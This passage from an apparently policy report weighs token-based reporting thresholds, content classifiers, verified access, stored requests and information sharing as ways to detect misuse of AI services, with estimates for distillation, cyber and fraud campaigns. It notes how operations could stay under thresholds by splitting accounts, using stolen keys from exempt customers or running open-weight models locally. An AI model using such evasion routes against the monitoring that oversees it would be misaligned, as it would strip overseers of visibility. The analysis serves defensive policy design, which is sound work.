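| Scam compound with 1,000 workers | 3.2 billion | 32% | No |
| 2025 cyber campaign at its peak | 6–22 billion | 60–220% | Only on the upper estimate |
| Alibaba's distillation at its peak | 10.5–259 billion | 105–2,600% | Yes |
| Hypothetical: daily summary for each SIM card in Mali | 87.5 billion | 875% | Only if it used an outside provider |

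Of the other distillation campaigns, those by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would exceed the threshold only if their exchanges were as long as agentic requests, and Xiaomi's would not exceed it even then.

If the rule applied to accounts instead of linked groups, it would miss Alibaba too, because Alibaba's accounts averaged at most 74 million tokens a day at the peak. The group behind the 2025 campaign could have stayed below the threshold with three accounts.

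The rule would also cover a few hundred lawful customers at each large provider. If use by Google's largest customers falls with rank at the same rate as between the 500th and the 2,000th, about 230 of them averaged more than the threshold of ten billion tokens a day (3.65 trillion a year) in the year to July 2026. The number is probably higher now, because Google's API volume grew by 45% between July and October. OpenRouter would also be reported, at 3,600 times the threshold, but the report wouldn't show who its users were.

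A lower threshold would catch more misuse. But on the same assumption about Google's customers, each tenfold reduction in the threshold would also cover four times as many lawful customers.

| Threshold per day | Lawful customers above it at one large provider | Misuse it would add |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 230 | Alibaba's distillation, possibly the 2025 campaign |
| 500 million | 1,400 | Scam compound, dating-app fraud, attack on 30 AI companies |
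| 50 million | 5,600 | One intrusion into a hardened network |
| 5 million | 22,000 | Malware, weapons software, investigations of religious groups |

The last row extrapolates a long way and could easily be several times too high or too low. Even at 5 million tokens, the influenza researcher would appear only under the higher estimate.

A cloud company that only rents out chips can't count tokens, so its reporting threshold would have to be in chips. Processing ten billion tokens a day takes 10 to 20 chips for a heavily cached agent and about 77 without caching. A great many ordinary companies rent chips in those numbers.

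### The case for a threshold anyway

The best argument for a high threshold is that it would take very little staff time. A regulator spending half an hour on each report could check 230 of them in about 115 hours, or three weeks' work for one person. Most of the customers would be well-known companies that need no second check.

In return, the regulator would see very large operations that nobody can explain. If a company with no product and no known staff were using 60 billion tokens a day, the regulator could reasonably ask why. That is about a hundred times the volume of the dating-app fraud, and no misuse on that scale is on record outside distillation. But fraud and surveillance can grow with the number of people they reach, so a much larger case is possible.

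Reports could also help investigators who later find a lead, such as an address in a victim's logs, but most attackers would never have reached the threshold. Basic identity and usage records for every customer would help these investigators more than reports on a few hundred large customers.

Caputo's exemption for trusted customers would reduce the work further, but someone with a key stolen from an exempt company could use tens of billions of tokens without triggering a report.

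### Ord's argument about inference scaling

In Toby Ord's account, governments based thresholds on training compute because more of it has usually meant a more capable model. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP therefore separates a few potentially dangerous models from the rest. But he argues that if users can get similar improvements by using more compute for inference, a model below the threshold can perform like one above it.

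An earlier version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), includes a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The exact exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8.

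Nobody could afford that much inference for every request, but a misuser may only need it for a few. Ord gives the example of someone who has stolen a model and wants information about chemical or biological weapons. That person doesn't need to serve millions of customers, so more models become good enough. Ord also expects identity checks, data-center monitoring and chip export controls to work less well, because inference doesn't have to happen in one huge data center and many more companies can supply it.

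A threshold on inference wouldn't solve this problem. If someone used 100,000 times the inference of an average human request, one question would take:

100,000 × 3,500 = 350 million tokens

That is 3.5% of the sample threshold, so the person could ask 28 such questions a day without appearing in a report.

In the earlier version, Ord also objected that counting inference toward a threshold would mean regulating how people use a model as well as the model itself. This objection matters less for misuse, since the aim is already to find harmful uses.

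Ord acknowledges that many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggest the same. Ord's conclusion also became milder between February and October 2025. The first version described training thresholds as close to broken, while the second recommends adjusting them and points out that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most compute.

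Companies can also use inference during training. They have a model generate long reasoning before it answers, then train a new model to give the same answers without the extra reasoning, and repeat the process. Ord is unsure how well this works for language models. If it works well, a dangerous task that takes 350 million tokens one year could take far fewer the next.

### How long a threshold would last

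Falling prices are the first problem for any fixed threshold. OpenRouter found that paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026 while spending grew only 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%. The average price for agentic keys fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in early November. Part of the decline is probably due to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and using more cached tokens, so the price of any one model fell less.

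At those agentic prices, 10 billion tokens cost $10,000 in January and $1,200 in November, which many more companies can afford. A threshold set in dollars would instead miss more use as prices fell. A limit of $10,000 a day would have allowed 10 billion tokens in January and 83 billion in November, and at the November price the 2025 campaign would no longer exceed it, even on the upper estimate.

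Lawful use is growing quickly too, mostly because of agents. Google's API volume grew about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. If every customer's use grew at that rate, the number of customers above a fixed threshold would grow 2.5-fold each year, from 230 to about 3,600 after three years. If use grew as fast as OpenRouter's weekly volume, which rose 46-fold in a year, the number would grow about tenfold in one year. A regulator could keep the number of reports steady by raising the threshold in line with total volume, but after one year of Google's growth the threshold would be 46 billion tokens, twice the upper estimate for the 2025 campaign.

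Better small models make misuse even harder for reporting rules to catch, because they do the same work with less compute and people can run them on their own hardware. Puri's simulated campaigns already need only a few old chips.

Falling token prices are the only trend that clearly favours thresholds. Larger token budgets lead to more successful attacks, so attackers have a reason to use more tokens as the price falls. But the daily threshold of 10 billion tokens would cover 137 median Zero Energy runs, so a group would have to attack about that many hardened networks a day to be reported. Even then, it could stay under the threshold by splitting the work among accounts.

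A simple formula combines these trends. Let R be an operation's use divided by the threshold. Suppose that each year models need e times fewer tokens for the same work, the regulator multiplies the threshold by v, and the operation does g times as much work. The operation drops below the threshold after:

Years = ln R ÷ ln(e × v ÷ g)

For the upper estimate of the 2025 campaign, R is 2.2. If the tokens needed halved and the threshold rose 4.6-fold each year, a campaign of the same size would fall below the threshold in about four months. If attackers also tripled their activity each year, that would take about eight months.

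Distillation should stay visible for longer, because the copier wants the output itself and so can't cut token use by much. On the higher estimate, Alibaba's campaign peaked at 26 times the threshold. If the threshold kept rising at the same rate and the campaign didn't grow, the campaign would stay above the threshold for about two years. If such campaigns grew as fast as the provider's total, they would never drop below it.

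The values of e and g are guesses, but the formula shows why no threshold setting works for long. A rising threshold soon misses the cyber campaign, and a fixed one produces thousands of reports on lawful customers.

### Which measures suit which harm

Four other measures don't depend on an operation being large. Providers already use all four to some extent, and the known cases suggest where each one helps.

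| Harm | Content classifiers | Access for verified users only | Stored requests | Sharing between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons advice | Best chance of stopping it | Keeps out most novices | Helps after an arrest | Helps if a banned user goes elsewhere |
| Weapons software | Weak if the user splits up the work | Little use for ordinary programming | Lets investigators connect sessions | Some help |
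| Cyber intrusions | Partial, since lawful testing looks similar | Useful for the most dangerous abilities | Very useful with a victim's logs | Very useful for stolen keys and addresses |
| Propaganda | Often works | Impractical | Helps to show who is responsible | Very useful |
| Fraud by conversation | Weak on any single exchange | Checks on the business could help | Reveals patterns across users | Useful, since the work may involve several models |
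| Surveillance | Catches some design work | Could block some contractors | Little use once the system runs locally | Little use once the system runs locally |
| Distillation | Catches repeated instructions | Makes new accounts harder to open | Helps to link accounts | Very useful against resellers |

Of these measures, only content classifiers can stop someone who needs ten answers and has passed an identity check. Their record in biology is mixed. They kept the influenza researcher on Anthropic's weakest models but let through the virus grant application.

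Verified access makes classifiers more practical by reducing false alarms. If the separate biology service that Redwood Research proposed handled one request in 10,000, the 11 million false alarms a day in the earlier example would fall to about 1,100, few enough for people to read. Identity checks wouldn't stop a real scientist with bad intentions, but the provider would know where that scientist works.

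Sharing would help most when a user moves between companies, as it did when OpenAI passed on a tip about the Kenyan tweets. A similar warning could have reached the American company that Zhipu turned to after Claude. Competitors have to be careful about antitrust law when they exchange customer information. Heim and Egan's suggestions for compute records, such as sending the information only to the government, could also work for misuse findings.

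None of these measures covers someone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. The best time to reduce that risk is before release, when tests with a large inference budget matter most. A company can add a classifier to a hosted model after a bad result, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Privacy and cost

Caputo accepts that monitoring inference would be more intrusive than counting large training runs, because the regulator would have to learn something about what the compute was for. Caputo also warns that a government with detailed powers to monitor AI use could abuse them. Heim and Egan reply that cloud companies already record each customer's compute use for billing, so controls based on those records need not reduce privacy. That is a good reply for usage totals, but it doesn't cover what happens after a customer is flagged,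 when someone has to ask about the customer's work or read it.

Cost was a prominent objection in 2024. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposed checks resembled those in banking and could be burdensome. The proposal defined cloud services so broadly that it included companies that only deliver web pages or look up internet addresses. Heim and Egan's version would cost less because it would apply only to heavy users of advanced AI chips, but it would miss most misusers because it would cover so few customers.

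ITIF, an American technology think tank, supported the goal of the 2024 checks in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the proposal's deficiencies would make them ineffective. Heim and Egan themselves warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to cloud companies in less regulated countries, so they recommended agreeing on common rules with other governments.

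Privacy is a much bigger obstacle to storing requests than cost. At four characters per token, the reference provider's traffic is about 160 terabytes of text a day, or 4.8 petabytes over 30 days. Storing all of it at a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte per month would cost roughly $100,000 a month, while the same traffic would bring in $4.8 million a day even at OpenRouter's low agentic price. But the store would contain medical questions, legal advice and company secrets, and thieves and governments would both want access to it. A provider could keep only the requests that its classifier flags, which would cut the stored text to about a thousandth if it flagged 0.1% of requests. But investigators could not then read any request the classifier had missed.
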